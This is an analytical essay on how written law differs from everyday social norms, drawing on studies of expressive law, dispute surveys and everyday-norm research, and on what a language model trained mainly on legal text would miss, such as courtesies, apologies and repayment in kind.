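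Legal text does not show how strong these effects are. A drinking age of 18 and a speed limit of 70 both appear in statutes as numbers, but people disapprove more of a shopkeeper who sells alcohol to a minor than of a driver who speeds. A reader who assumed equal disapproval would overestimate how harshly people judge the driver.

### Why a law might change a norm

One theory is that people learn from a law what others approve of. Imagine that most people in a city dislike smoke at bus stops, but each thinks the others don't mind. The council then bans smoking there. Because council members want to be reelected, residents infer that the ban is popular. Smokers now expect glares, and nonsmokers feel confident enough to glare. The norm could change even if the police never wrote a ticket. Richard McAdams is the best-known defender of this theory, and Nay adopts his view of legislation as a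 kind of opinion poll.

Some evidence fits this view. Several Swiss cantons used to require citizens to vote, usually with a fine of less than a dollar for staying home. Patricia Funk found that turnout fell when they abolished the duty, which the loss of such a small fine can't easily explain. Margaret Tankard and Elizabeth Paluck studied Americans around the time of the Supreme Court's 2015 decision in favor of same-sex marriage. After the ruling, people thought that more of their fellow citizens supported same-sex marriage, though their own opinions hardly changed. Bicchieri would call this a change in normative expectations but not in personal morals.

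Another theory is that obeying the law is itself a norm, so people disapprove of any illegal conduct. Lane and colleagues attribute this theory to Robert Cooter and to McAdams and Rasmusen's *Norms in Law and Economics* (2005). It probably explains part of what Lane and colleagues found, but on its own it predicts a similar fall in approval for every law, and the falls for alcohol and speeding differed.

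Lane and colleagues prefer an explanation based on what lawbreaking reveals about a person. In a simplified version of their model, a shopkeeper makes a profit *t* from a sale and feels a cost in conscience *c* from selling to someone so young. If he breaks the law, there is a probability *p* that he will be caught and pay a penalty *K*. He sells

- just above the legal age if *c* < *t*
- just below it if *c* < *t* − *pK*

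Suppose the profit from a sale is £10, the penalty is £50, the chance of getting caught is 10 percent, and shopkeepers' consciences are spread evenly between £0 and £20. When the sale is legal, every shopkeeper with a conscience below £10 sells, and the sellers' average conscience is £5. When it is illegal, the expected penalty of £5 halves the gain, so only shopkeepers with a conscience below £5 sell, and the average falls to £2.50. The harm to the customer is the same, but neighbors who hear about the illegal sale have good reason to think worse of the seller. The full model also subtracts the loss of reputation from the seller's gain, and allows for strangers who learn of the offense only from a criminal record.

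This explanation predicts weaker effects where people often break the law by accident or where the police can't measure the offense accurately, because an offense then reveals less about the offender. Participants thought speeding and drink-driving fit this description better than the other offenses did. A separate group expected people in the scenarios who had crossed the legal line to be less honest, with smaller differences for drivers. The experiments do not test the theory that law reveals public opinion, because Lane and colleagues designed them on the assumption that the exact position of the line carries no information about it.

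People may also react differently to the same law. Nadler (2017), in *Expressive Law, Social Norms, and Social Groups*, argues that a person's response to a law usually depends on the groups they are committed to. If a state requires motorcyclists to wear helmets, a commuter may take this as a sign that sensible people wear them, while a member of a motorcycle club may see going without one as a mark of loyalty.

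### Settling for what a court would give

Most divorcing couples reach an agreement without a trial. In *Bargaining in the Shadow of the Law* (1979), Robert Mnookin and Lewis Kornhauser argued that the law affects the terms anyway, because each spouse can reject an offer worse than what a judge would probably order. If they are right, someone who knows the law can predict a good deal about unpublished agreements.

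Suppose a couple has $100,000 to divide, both expect a judge to give the wife $60,000, and a trial would cost each of them $5,000. She is better off settling for anything above $55,000, and he is better off paying anything below $65,000, so they will probably agree on an amount in between. If the legislature changes the rule so that a judge would give her $50,000, the range becomes $45,000 to $55,000.

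The prediction fails if the spouses disagree about what the judge will do. If she expects $70,000 and he thinks she would get $50,000, she will accept no less than $65,000 and he will offer no more than $55,000. Vague legal standards make such disagreements more likely. Judges decide custody by the "best interests of the child", and parents often can't tell how a judge will apply that standard. Mnookin and Kornhauser worried that the parent who was more afraid of losing the child would give up money to avoid the risk, so the agreement would depend on the parents' fears as well as on the law.

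The law also has little effect on a settlement when the parties cannot realistically threaten to go to court, and most of Ellickson's ranchers and Macaulay's sellers could not. Former spouses have less of a relationship to protect, although those with children have to deal with each other for years.

Even people who settle claims for a living may use a simpler rule than the law's. The sociologist H. Laurence Ross studied insurance adjusters in the 1960s, when most American states denied any compensation to a driver who was even partly at fault. Adjusters often paid such drivers something, and they usually blamed the car behind for a rear-end collision without looking closely at who had been careless. The law still mattered to these settlements, but someone who had read only court opinions would have expected many injured drivers to get nothing.

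Legal text should therefore predict private agreements best when the rule is clear, the stakes are high, both sides have lawyers, and neither side cares much about staying on good terms. American states now publish formulas for child support, and a reader could use them to estimate what many divorced parents pay. The formulas wouldn't help the reader predict who has the children at Thanksgiving, or whether a father should come inside when he picks them up.

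### Pressure valves and bulwarks

If lawmakers respond to norms and people respond to laws, laws and norms should become more alike over time. Edwards's main example is same-sex marriage. Thirty American states amended their constitutions to ban it between 1998 and 2008. By about 2011 a majority of Americans supported same-sex marriage, and in 2015 the Supreme Court made it a constitutional right. He thinks law and public opinion sometimes moved each other forward during these years, and at other times opinion moved ahead while the states resisted.

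His second example is marijuana. Support for legalizing it passed 50 percent at around the same time, and Colorado and other states soon changed their laws. He admits that people may want a drug to be legal without approving of its use.

Bulwarks, one of Edwards's two terms for what keeps law and norms apart, protect a law from public pressure to change it. One kind is political capture, in which a small group with a lot at stake controls the political process. Passengers are furious when an airline sells the same seat twice, but overbooking is profitable, and Edwards thinks the airlines' influence keeps it legal. He may be right, though his evidence is mainly that attempts at reform have failed.

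The other kind of bulwark is a constitutional right. Forty-eight states had banned desecration of the American flag when the Supreme Court ruled in 1989 that burning it was protected speech. Congress passed a new ban the same year, and the Court struck that down too. In polls from 1995 to 2006, at least 55 percent of Americans wanted a constitutional amendment against flag desecration, but an amendment needs much more support than that. Campaign finance may involve both kinds of bulwark. Large majorities want limits on political spending, and reformers used to blame the lack of limits on politicians who depended on rich donors. Since *Citizens United* in 2010, the Constitution has also been an obstacle, because the Court held that corporations and unions have a right to spend money independently on elections.

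Lenient policing of the speed limit is one of the pressure valves that keep the demand for change from building up. In Waldo, Florida, the police became notorious for enforcing the limit strictly on the highway through town. Drivers were outraged, and some private citizens put up a billboard outside town to warn others. The town disbanded the department in 2014, after it came out that the police had a ticket quota.

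Leniency also lets officers choose whom to stop. In *Whren v. United States* (1996), two Black men argued that the police had pulled them over for a minor traffic violation because of their race. The Supreme Court accepted that this might be true but held that the officers' motives did not matter if they had reason to believe a violation had occurred.

Informal punishment is the other pressure valve, and Edwards's example is violence against abortion clinics. Attackers struck American abortion providers more than 300 times between 1973 and 2003. In areas where they had murdered a provider, the number of abortions at clinics fell by over 60 percent. The example fits his theory badly, because he defines unacceptable behavior as what most people object to, and Americans were deeply divided on abortion. The attackers were a minority enforcing their own norm on everyone else. Legal protection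 can also end after decades, as it did when the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in 2022 and many states then banned it.

Some of these gaps are visible in legal text, but others aren't. Someone who read the state flag laws together with the Supreme Court's decisions would learn that most Americans condemned burning the flag but could not punish it. The regulations on overbooking set out what an airline owes passengers it turns away, but they don't mention that most people think selling a seat twice is unfair. Florida's traffic laws were the same in Waldo as in the next town, where drivers could expect the police to ignore a few miles an hour over the limit.

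## How much everyday conduct legal text covers, and how often it matches

Teaching AI systems norms from law would work best if legal text covered most everyday conduct and usually agreed with accepted norms. Nay treats law as the best available summary of a society's values, while Kolt and colleagues say it encodes only a small subset of them. Neither claim is based on a count. Legal theorists disagree similarly. According to Edwards, Tamanaha thinks gaps between law and norms are typical. Edwards himself leaves the question open because he cares more about why gaps last than how common they are.

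Researchers have partly measured how much everyday conduct legal text covers and how often it matches social norms. Their evidence is fairly good on cases where the law is silent or people don't use it, but weaker on cases where law and norms conflict, because scholars tend to write about the conflicts they find striking.

### Fifteen behaviors in ten situations

The Global Study of Everyday Norms is useful for finding conduct that legal text doesn't cover, because it asks about behavior so ordinary that few legislators would think of it. Kimmo Eriksson and a large international team surveyed 25,422 people in 90 societies between July 2023 and May 2024 and published the results in *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (2025).

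The team combined 15 behaviors with 10 situations to make 150 cases. The behaviors were arguing, laughing, cursing, kissing, crying, singing, talking, flirting, listening to headphones, reading a newspaper, bargaining, eating, resting, shouting in anger and using a mobile phone. The situations were a funeral, a library, a workplace, a job interview, a restaurant, a public park, a city sidewalk, a bus, the movies and a party. Participants rated a random selection of cases on a six-point scale from "extremely inappropriate" to "extremely appropriate", and each case received about 5,560 ratings.

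The table sorts a dozen of these cases by what American legal text contains about them. These examples show the range of possibilities, so the number of cases in each row can't be used to estimate how the other 138 divide.

| What the legal text contains | Cases |
|---|---|
| A rule against the conduct in at least one city | Eating on a bus (Washington, D.C.); using a phone at the movies (New York); resting on a sidewalk, if that means lying down in the daytime (San Francisco) |
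| A rule against extreme forms only | Flirting at work; kissing in a job interview; shouting at a funeral |
| A rule that mostly protects the conduct | Cursing on a sidewalk |
| No rule about the conduct | Wearing headphones at a funeral; laughing in a library; crying in a job interview; reading a newspaper at the movies; bargaining in a restaurant |

Legal coverage is patchy even in the first row. New York's council banned phone calls during performances in 2003, overriding the veto of the mayor, who thought the ban couldn't be enforced. People in other cities also glare at someone who takes a call during a film, but most of those cities have no such law.

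The cases in the second row matter more, because a careless count would treat them as covered. American employment law forbids sexual harassment when it is severe or persistent enough to change someone's working conditions. In *Oncale v. Sundowner* (1998), the Supreme Court said this law is not a "general civility code" and does not forbid ordinary flirtation. A reader of the opinion would learn when conduct becomes illegal, but colleagues start to disapprove well before then.

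The last row depends on what counts as law addressing something. The owner of a movie theater may ask a customer with a rustling newspaper to leave, and a customer who refuses becomes a trespasser. Employers and party hosts have similar powers. In this sense, property law covers nearly everything people do indoors. But it only gives someone the power to decide what is allowed, so a model trained on all of property law would still not learn that rustling a newspaper is unwelcome in a movie theater.

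*Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026), by three of the study's researchers, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, describes such rules as largely unwritten. The survey suggests one reason why legislatures don't regulate them. Participants could say whether the main problem with a behavior was that it was vulgar, inconsiderate or lacking in sense. Whether they found it vulgar depended mostly on the behavior, while whether they thought it lacked sense depended mostly on the place, as with the newspaper at the movies. Legislators have little reason to ban behavior that is merely odd, and they could hardly list every place where each behavior is odd.

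Norms can also change without any sign of it in the law. The team compared its ratings of twelve behaviors with ratings from a study twenty years earlier. Crying had become more acceptable in all 22 societies compared, and listening to headphones in 21 of them. Legislatures probably didn't amend any statutes in response. Flirting had become less acceptable in 18 of the 22, and legal text may contain some evidence of that change, since courts and legislatures dealt with many harassment complaints in those years.

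Mälardalen University's *Global study reveals similarities and differences between everyday norms* (2025) reports that people all over the world accept headphones on the street and reject them at a funeral. The participants' average age was 27, and more than half were students. An older sample might have been less accepting of headphones, but it would probably have agreed about funerals, because ratings differed more between situations than between cultures. A model could therefore guess many local norms from what people do elsewhere, but it would need training text that describes that behavior, and legal text seldom covers things like wearing headphones.

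### Rules of thumb and their legal labels

Social Chemistry 101, the collection of rules of thumb by Forbes and colleagues, starts from situations that people wrote about rather than a researcher's list, so it includes both serious and trivial matters. One rule, written in response to a situation where someone wants to call the police on the neighbors, is "It is expected that you report crimes." This norm is stricter than the law in most American states, where an ordinary witness has no general duty to report a crime.

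Workers could label an action in the collection legal, illegal or tolerated. Even a very high share of "legal" labels would not show how often no law addresses an action, because the label also covers actions that courts have ruled legal. Workers repeatedly marked making dinner instead of eating out as legal, which is correct because no law forbids it. Burning a flag is also legal in the United States, but the Supreme Court has ruled on that question.

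The workers who labeled the rules of thumb were also guessing about the law. In 2001, John Darley, Kevin Carlsmith and Paul Robinson tested residents of four American states on laws that differed between those states, such as those on whether a person must help a stranger in danger. Residents knew little about their own state's rules and tended to assume that the law agreed with their moral views. If the workers did the same, their labels would overstate how closely law and norms match.

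It is also uncertain how widely people share the 292,000 rules. Galarnyk, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?*, point out that a single worker labeled most of them, that all the workers lived in the United States, and that the data dates from November 2019 to May 2020. For 400 of the rules, 50 workers each estimated what share of people would agree. Galarnyk and colleagues scored the consistency of these estimates at −0.032, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

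The low score is less of a problem than it sounds, because the measure can fall near zero even when nearly everyone chooses one of two neighboring answers, as people might for a rule against running a blender at dawn. Still, the collection is better evidence that there are many everyday rules than that any one of them is a norm in Bicchieri's sense, which requires people to expect each other to follow it.

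### From a thousand grievances to fifty lawsuits

The best-known figures on how often people use their legal rights come from the Civil Litigation Research Project, which surveyed about 5,000 American households in 1980. About 40 percent reported that someone in the household had had a serious problem in the previous three years, such as an injury, a bad purchase or a quarrel with a landlord, usually with at least $1,000 at stake.

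Richard Miller and Austin Sarat then traced what people did about these grievances. A grievance became a claim when someone asked the other side to put things right, and a dispute when the other side refused at least part of the claim. The table gives the numbers per 1,000 grievances.

| | Claims | Disputes | Consulted a lawyer | Filed in court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All grievances | 718 | 449 | 103 | 50 |
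| Injuries and accidents | 857 | 201 | 116 | 38 |
| Discrimination | 294 | 216 | 29 | 8 |
| Problems after a divorce | 879 | 765 | 588 | 451 |

Most people with a serious grievance complained about it, and more than a third of those who complained got what they asked for without a dispute. Only one grievance in twenty led to a court filing. Far fewer would have led to a published opinion, since most lawsuits settle and trial judges publish opinions in only some of those that don't settle.

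The share of grievances that reached court varies widely between the rows. Former spouses went to court over almost half of theirs, so court files should give a fairly full picture of what they fight about, though not of how they behave when they get along. People who felt they had suffered discrimination went to court over fewer than one in a hundred of their grievances, and most never complained to the other side. Anyone who compared how common the two problems are by counting lawsuits would be off by a factor of more than fifty.

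The survey's threshold of $1,000 in 1980, roughly $4,000 now, makes all these rates too high for everyday life. It would exclude nearly every dispute over stray cattle in Shasta County, where almost nobody sued.

Later surveys of legal needs ask about a wider range of problems. The World Justice Project published one in 2019 that covered more than 100,000 people in 101 countries. About half had faced a legal problem in the previous two years. Of these, 29 percent had sought advice, and 17 percent had taken the problem to a court, an official or some other third party. The 17 percent isn't directly comparable to the 5 percent in the American study, because it includes mediators and government offices as well as courts. But both surveys found that most people with a legal problem didn't take it to anyone who could have ruled on it.

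People who don't seek legal help for a problem may be unable to afford it. In a 2022 survey by the Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States, low-income Americans had sought legal help for only about a quarter of the problems that affected them seriously. Almost half of those who had gone without help for some problem gave cost as a reason. When cost is the reason, their not seeking help is little evidence of what they think a decent person does. Others don't regard their problems as legal. When the sociologist Rebecca Sandefur asked residents of a Midwestern city about problems in areas such as money, housing and work, they described only 9 percent of them as legal.

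The figures show that people very often don't use the law, but they combine those who forgave a neighbor, those who couldn't afford a lawyer and those who feared losing their jobs. Only those who forgave a neighbor were following a norm. Ellickson and Macaulay could tell these groups apart because they asked people why they had not sued.

### Speeding, jaywalking and copying

Speeding is the standard example of a conflict between law and norms. Edwards suggests, as an illustration, that on an American highway with a limit of 65 miles an hour, other drivers accept anything up to about 79. In Britain, government road sensors recorded about 45 percent of cars exceeding the motorway limit of 70 in free-flowing traffic in 2023. The figure was almost the same on roads with a limit of 30, but only about 10 percent on single-lane rural roads with a limit of 60, where bends and slower traffic hold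 drivers back.

These figures measure only conduct, but a norm also depends on what people approve of. The experiments by Lane and colleagues suggest that many British drivers break the speed limit while thinking somewhat worse of others who do. The law and the norm conflict at 74 mph, when hardly anyone objects, but probably no longer do at 95 mph.

Official documents sometimes record how much lawbreaking is tolerated, though most tolerated lawbreaking has no such document. British police chiefs, for example, publish guidance that suggests taking action at 10 percent plus 2 miles an hour over the speed limit, which is 79 on a motorway. A model trained on this guidance as well as the statute would guess much more accurately how fast British drivers go.

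France and Japan both forbid pedestrians to cross against a red light. Marie Pelé and colleagues watched people at crossings with signals in both countries and reported in 2017 that 42 percent of the French pedestrians crossed on red, compared with 2 percent of the Japanese. A reader who relied on the legal texts would expect similar behavior in both countries and would be badly wrong about one of them.

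New York City banned jaywalking in 1958, and New Yorkers were known for ignoring the rule. In 2023 the police issued fewer than 500 tickets in a city of more than eight million people, and over 90 percent of those went to Black or Latino pedestrians. This supports Edwards's warning that an unenforced law can still burden a minority. The city council later voted to let people cross outside crosswalks and against the signal, as long as they yield to traffic with the right of way. The change took effect in February 2025. Law and norm now match, but for more than sixty years the city's code did not reflect what New Yorkers expected of each other on an empty street.

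The most extravagant estimate of a conflict concerns copyright. In "Infringement Nation" (2007), the legal scholar John Tehranian followed an imaginary law professor through an ordinary day. The professor quotes whole emails when he replies to them, hands out articles in class, forwards photographs that a friend took and goes swimming with a cartoon character tattooed on his shoulder. Tehranian counted 83 infringements. American law allows damages of up to $150,000 for a willful infringement, so

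83 × $150,000 = $12.45 million a day

or about $4.5 billion a year, without any illegal downloading.

The total depends on the worst assumption at each step. At the ordinary minimum of $750, the same day would cost $62,250. Many of the 83 acts would cost nothing, because a court would find fair use or infer that a friend who emails you a photograph doesn't mind if you forward it. The copyright owner must also usually have registered the work beforehand to claim this kind of damages, which few people do with an email. Tehranian's example still shows that the statute's wording is a very poor guide to what people think of forwarding a photograph. A reader who also knew the court decisions on fair use would do better, though judges have never had to rule on most of the things his professor does.

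### Where people and criminal codes agree

Scholars have measured agreement between law and social norms less often than disagreement, because agreement is less interesting to write about. The main exception is criminal law. In *Justice, Liability, and Blame* (1995), Paul Robinson and John Darley reported eighteen studies in which ordinary Americans read short accounts of possible crimes and decided how much punishment, if any, each person deserved. Robinson and Darley compared the answers with the Model Penal Code, a draft code that many states have used to write their own.

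One disagreement was about attempted crimes. The Code punishes a "substantial step" toward most crimes as severely as the completed crime. Participants were much more lenient, especially toward someone who had only begun to prepare. They also gave lighter punishments to people who helped with a crime than to the person who carried it out, while the Code generally treats the two alike.

These are disagreements about how much to blame someone. Robinson and Darley's participants agreed that theft and murder were wrong. In a later study by Robinson and the psychologist Robert Kurzban, people ranked 24 short descriptions of thefts, frauds and assaults by how much punishment each deserved, and their rankings were nearly the same. They agreed much less about drugs and prostitution.

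In the 1990s, Peter Rossi and Richard Berk made a more direct comparison by asking about 1,700 Americans to sentence people convicted of federal crimes and checking the answers against the official sentencing guidelines. The typical sentence people chose was close to the guideline for most crimes. Crack cocaine trafficking was a clear exception, with guidelines far harsher than the public wanted. Congress narrowed the gap between sentences for crack and powder cocaine in 2010.

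This is good evidence that law can serve as a lower bound. If a model learned from criminal codes which kinds of violence, theft and fraud are worst, most people would accept its ranking. It would be wrong more often about attempts, accomplices and drugs, where it would tend to be too severe.

### Why there is no single percentage

The percentage of norms that law covers depends on what counts as one norm. "Be quiet at the movies" could be a single norm or separate norms about talking, singing, arguing and phones, which is how the Global Study divides it.

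Coverage also depends on which behaviors the researchers choose to list. If lawyers found a rule for 30 of the study's 150 cases, coverage would be 20 percent. If the researchers had also listed hitting, stealing, spitting, vandalism and indecent exposure, and the law forbade all five in all ten situations, coverage would rise to 80 of 200 cases, or 40 percent, without any change in law or society.

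Then there is the matter of weight. If *cᵢ* is 1 when the law addresses norm *i* and 0 when it doesn't, and *wᵢ* is how much that norm counts, then

coverage = (*w₁c₁* + *w₂c₂* + … + *wₙcₙ*) / (*w₁* + *w₂* + … + *wₙ*)

The legal text includes the norm against hitting people who annoy you, but not the norms of greeting your colleagues or waiting your turn in line.

| How the norms count | Greeting | Waiting | Not hitting | Coverage |
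|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally | 1 | 1 | 1 | 33% |
| By occasions to follow them each year | 500 | 100 | 20 | 3% |
| By how bad it is to break them, out of 100 | 1 | 2 | 97 | 97% |

The numbers are invented, but the two sides do weigh norms differently. The last row matters most to someone worried about AI systems that defraud or injure people, while the middle row is more relevant to someone building an assistant to write emails and sit in on meetings. They could agree on every fact in the table and still describe the law's coverage in opposite terms.

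Data on what troubles people doesn't settle how much weight each kind of conduct should get. Nautilus describes an analysis of 369,161 posts on a Reddit forum where users ask whether they have behaved badly. Family was the most frequent subject, at 21 percent, followed by the workplace at 8.4 percent and weddings at 4.2 percent. More than 80 percent of the posts involved people with an identifiable relationship. Most of the posts therefore concern the kinds of relationships in which Ellickson and Macaulay found that people avoid using the law. The forum's users also judged dishonesty more harshly than intentional harm, and much dishonesty is lawful. A man who lies to his sister about being too ill to attend her wedding breaks no law, though lying to a bank to get a loan is a crime. So law may leave out some conduct that people take very seriously, as well as minor matters such as table manners.

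But people post on such a forum when they are unsure, or when they want strangers to take their side. They rarely ask about obvious wrongs such as robbing a pharmacy, so the posts undercount norms that are set in law and accepted by nearly everyone.

The second number, the share of covered norms that law matches, has a different problem, which is that the famous examples, such as speeding, jaywalking and copyright, are famous because law and norms conflict there. No one has drawn a random sample of laws about everyday conduct and checked how many match what people expect. Such a sample would include many ordinary matches, such as driving on the correct side of the road, and many rules with no everyday norm to match. Edwards reports that Tamanaha cites securities regulation as law without any counterpart in social custom. Edwards replies that it may be rooted in a norm of honesty. That is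 plausible, but few people learned that norm from securities regulation.

### Sampling ordinary days

A study could narrow the disagreement by sampling conduct instead of choosing examples. Researchers might recruit people in several towns, including pairs under the same state's law, and message their phones at random times to ask what they last did that affected someone else. Other residents would then say whether most people in town do the same and whether most think they should, which are Bicchieri's two expectations. As in the experiments by Lane and colleagues, the researchers could pay residents for correctly predicting each other's answers.

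Two lawyers, working separately and without seeing the residents' answers, would search for any statute, regulation or published opinion about each act. They would record whether the law was silent, agreed with the norm or conflicted with it, and how often they disagreed. To measure how often people leave legal rights unused, the researchers would ask residents about their grievances every few months for a year or two. They would ask those who had let a right go whether the reason was cost, fear or a feeling that decent people don't insist on it. They could then report coverage under several sets of weights and let readers choose among them.

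To test the proposal itself, the researchers would also ask two groups of people from another country to predict what the residents expect of each other, and give the legal text to only one group. The group without the text might do quite well, because so many everyday norms are similar around the world, so only the difference between the groups would show what people learned from the text. If the group with the text did much better on a random sample of ordinary acts, Nay's case would be stronger than the fieldwork suggests. If it did better only on crimes, traffic and divorce, that would support the more modest claim by Kolt and colleagues.

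## What a model trained mainly on legal text would miss or distort

How much the gaps between law and informal norms would matter for an AI system depends on how its developers use legal text. They could train a model almost entirely on it, give a general model further training on it, or reward a model that already knows informal norms for following legal ones. Ellickson, Macaulay and Bernstein studied people, not language models, so any account of what these models would get wrong is an inference from their fieldwork and from how training works.

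### Three ways to train a model on law

Some researchers have trained small models on legal text alone, though not to teach them social norms. *PARAMANU-AYN* (2024) describes one trained on Indian legal documents, with 88 million parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts).

A more revealing example came out of worries about copyright. Min, Gururangan and colleagues (2023), in *SILO Language Models*, trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters only on text in the public domain. Court decisions are in the public domain and most modern writing is not, so 86 percent of the text was legal. Most of the rest was old books. They compared this model with Pythia, a model of similar size that had trained on a much broader collection, by measuring each one's perplexity on different kinds of writing:

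perplexity = exp(−[log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)] / n)

Lower perplexity is better. A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones.

| Kind of text | Mostly legal model | Pythia |
|---|---|---|
| Court opinions | 5.3 | 5.6 |
| Old books | 15.2 | 13.1 |
| Office emails | 18.6 | 6.9 |
| Web pages | 37.8 | 11.5 |
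| Amazon product reviews | 81.1 | 22.9 |

The mostly legal model was slightly better than Pythia at predicting court opinions and much worse at predicting messages between people and complaints about products. This is only indirect evidence about norms, because perplexity also depends on vocabulary and style. The mostly legal model had also trained on far less text than Pythia, which probably explains part of the difference.

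Access to ordinary text fixed much of the problem. Min and colleagues gave a related model, trained on computer code as well as law, a store of emails to draw on when making predictions. Its perplexity on emails fell from 13.2 to 5.9, which was better than Pythia's without such a store. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) reports a similar weakness in a model trained on a wider range of openly licensed text. The collection had few personal blogs or pages about hobbies, and the model did worse on everyday common sense than models trained on web pages.

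Developers who want a legal model can instead start with a general one and train it further on law. The new training can overwrite what the model learned before, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. *LegalOne* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a small general model on 10 billion tokens of legal text and regularly tested how well it still predicted Chinese Wikipedia. How much it forgot depended on the order of the legal documents.

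The loss is often modest. According to *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025), models that specialized in code or mathematics forgot a small to moderate amount, and larger models forgot less. In *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026), further training to update models' knowledge changed their average score on thirteen tests by no more than 0.01. A test of everyday common sense was the only one on which any model lost more than 0.02. To limit the loss, developers can mix some of the earlier, general text back in, which *Beyond Static Models* (2026) describes as simple and often effective.

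None of these studies tested manners, but they suggest that a large general model would retain most informal norms after further training on law. It might, however, give the legal answer more readily.

A model can also keep all its knowledge of informal norms and stop acting on it. Suppose developers reward answers that follow the law. In a common form of this training, the ideal result is

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

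where a smaller β lets the reward change the model more. Say a general model advises people to apologize 70 percent of the time and to work out what they legally owe 30 percent of the time. Lawyers rate its answers, as Nay proposes, and give one point for the legal answer and none for the apology. With β at 0.5, the share of legal answers rises to 76 percent. With β at 0.25, it rises to 96 percent. If someone asked this model what neighbors expect, it might still describe the apology perfectly well.

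The result is very different if developers only penalize answers that break the law. Apologizing is legal, so the model would still recommend it 70 percent of the time. Kolt and colleagues suggest both kinds of method. They would base the principles used in training on legal rules and also use filters to check whether a proposed action is illegal. The filters are much less likely to stop the model from recommending courtesy. Kolt and colleagues also warn that a system could do harm if it followed the wording of the law but ignored background norms and conventions.

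### What reweighting can and cannot fix

A developer who knows that lawsuits are rare in life and common in legal text could try to correct for this. The usual method, importance weighting, makes some training examples count for more than others:

weight = frequency in life / frequency in text

The invented figures below are for what happens after a neighbor's animal gets onto someone's land.

| Response | Share in life | Share in legal text | Weight |
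|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone the owner and overlook the loss | 80% | 5% | 16 |
| Owner repairs the damage in person | 15% | 0% | None (15 ÷ 0) |
| Complain to an official | 3% | 15% | 0.2 |
| Sue | 2% | 80% | 0.025 |

Without weights, a model trained on 1,000 of these descriptions would predict a lawsuit 80 percent of the time. With weights, the 50 telephone calls count as 800, the 150 complaints as 30 and the 800 lawsuits as 20, for a total of 850. The model then predicts a telephone call 94 percent of the time and a lawsuit about 2 percent of the time. This is a great improvement, but the model still never predicts that the owner will come over and repair the damage, because the descriptions include no examples of this and weighting can't add any.

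Fang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems*, prove the general result. A model's real error is the sum, over every kind of response, of

life share × error on that response

Weighted training measures

text share × (life share / text share) × error on that response

The text share cancels, so the two sums are equal if the text includes every response that occurs in life. If the text leaves one out, the weighted sum has no term for it and is always too low. Suppose the model's error is 1 on each of the three responses in the text and 10 on repairs, which the text omits. Its real error is 0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × 10 = 2.35, but training measures only 0.85. If the error on repairs rose to 100, training would still measure 0.85 and so would not reduce it. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers*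 (2021) gives a medical example, in which no weighting can make a sample without women represent a population that includes them.

A model may still guess correctly about cases it has never seen. Fang and colleagues showed this with red and blue points on a grid of four squares, using training data from only the two left squares. Weighting worked well with one arrangement of the colors and failed completely with another. A law-trained model might guess that a neighbor could repair the damage, since courts sometimes order people to put things right, but it would have little reason to think that neighbors prefer this to cash.

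Even when legal text includes a response, a few examples may have to carry too much weight. Statisticians estimate how many equally weighted examples a weighted set is worth by dividing the square of the total weight by the sum of the squared weights. Here that is 850² / 12,806, so the 1,000 descriptions are worth only about 56 equally weighted ones. *Mandoline* (2021) describes the same difficulty when only a handful of training examples resemble the cases of interest.

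Those 50 telephone calls are also unlikely to be typical. A judge usually mentions a call because it failed and the neighbors ended up in court, so calls that settled the matter are almost absent from the text. Weighting the 50 calls by 16 would teach the model that people telephone first and that calling does no good.

Developers would also need the shares in the "life" column, which they can't get from legal text. Someone would have to ask people, as Ellickson did, and developers could then train the model directly on the answers. Fang and colleagues' solution is similar. They add a few examples from the missing part to the training data, and in the grid experiment four extra points, one in each square, were enough. If the same holds for manners, developers might need only a modest number of accounts of neighbors getting along.

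### Courtesies and repayment in kind

A model trained mainly on legal text would probably err most often by leaving things out. Ranchers in Shasta County who found a stray and didn't know its owner put it in the truck the next time they drove cattle to auction, so that the state's brand inspector could return it. The inspector told Ellickson that ranchers dropped off about 300 animals a year and typically asked for nothing. Under California's statute on strays, a landowner entitled to seize an animal notifies the state's Director of Agriculture, claims the cost of feeding it and may eventually have it sold. A model could learn every step of this procedure without learning that ranchers returned strays through the brand inspector.

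Legal text would also teach a model to answer harm with money. A court that finds for the victim of a trespass usually awards damages, so judges have to put a dollar value on harm such as a trampled garden. Neighbors in Shasta County preferred repayment in kind, and one rancher who had paid a bill for feeding his stray animals called the request for money a "cheap move".

If a woman borrows a friend's bicycle and bends the front wheel, an assistant trained mainly on legal text might tell her to get a quote for the repair and offer to pay that amount "in full settlement". Her friend would probably rather have an apology and the bicycle back with a new wheel.

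Apologies often appear in legal text as evidence that someone was at fault. Many American states have passed laws to keep certain apologies out of court, especially those that doctors make to patients. A model that learned about apologies mainly from cases and statutes could reasonably infer that apologizing is dangerous and advise the woman not to do it.

### Rules for people who have fallen out

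A model trained mainly on legal text would also tend to apply what Bernstein calls end-game norms to relationships that are going well, treating friends and regular customers as if they were about to become enemies. Ellickson quotes the legal scholar Marc Galanter's observation that Americans mostly sue strangers or people they have already broken off relations with.

Suppose a piano teacher has taught the same child for five years, and the parents are two weeks late with this month's fee. Her standard agreement allows a $15 late charge. She asks an AI assistant to write to them. A model trained on disputes over unpaid fees might cite the agreement, add the charge and set a deadline. That letter would be sensible if the family had stopped coming and ignored three messages, but parents who will be back on Tuesday would take it to mean that she had run out of patience or wanted to be rid of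 them.

People who take disputes to lawyers or courts may also be unusual. Apart from the dispute between Heinz and Ellis, Ellickson found only one over trespassing animals in which the victim had consulted a lawyer. Tom Hailey, whom people considered reclusive, found Curtis McCall's cattle on his land. McCall acted as if they had wandered in, but Hailey then found a salt block that McCall had apparently put out for them. Hailey saw a lawyer, and McCall paid him a small sum. Other residents called the four men in these disputes "bad apples" or "odd ducks". Ellickson also cites studies of eighteenth-century Plymouth, Massachusetts, and a Bavarian village, which found that people on the edges of local society were more likely than others to end up in court.

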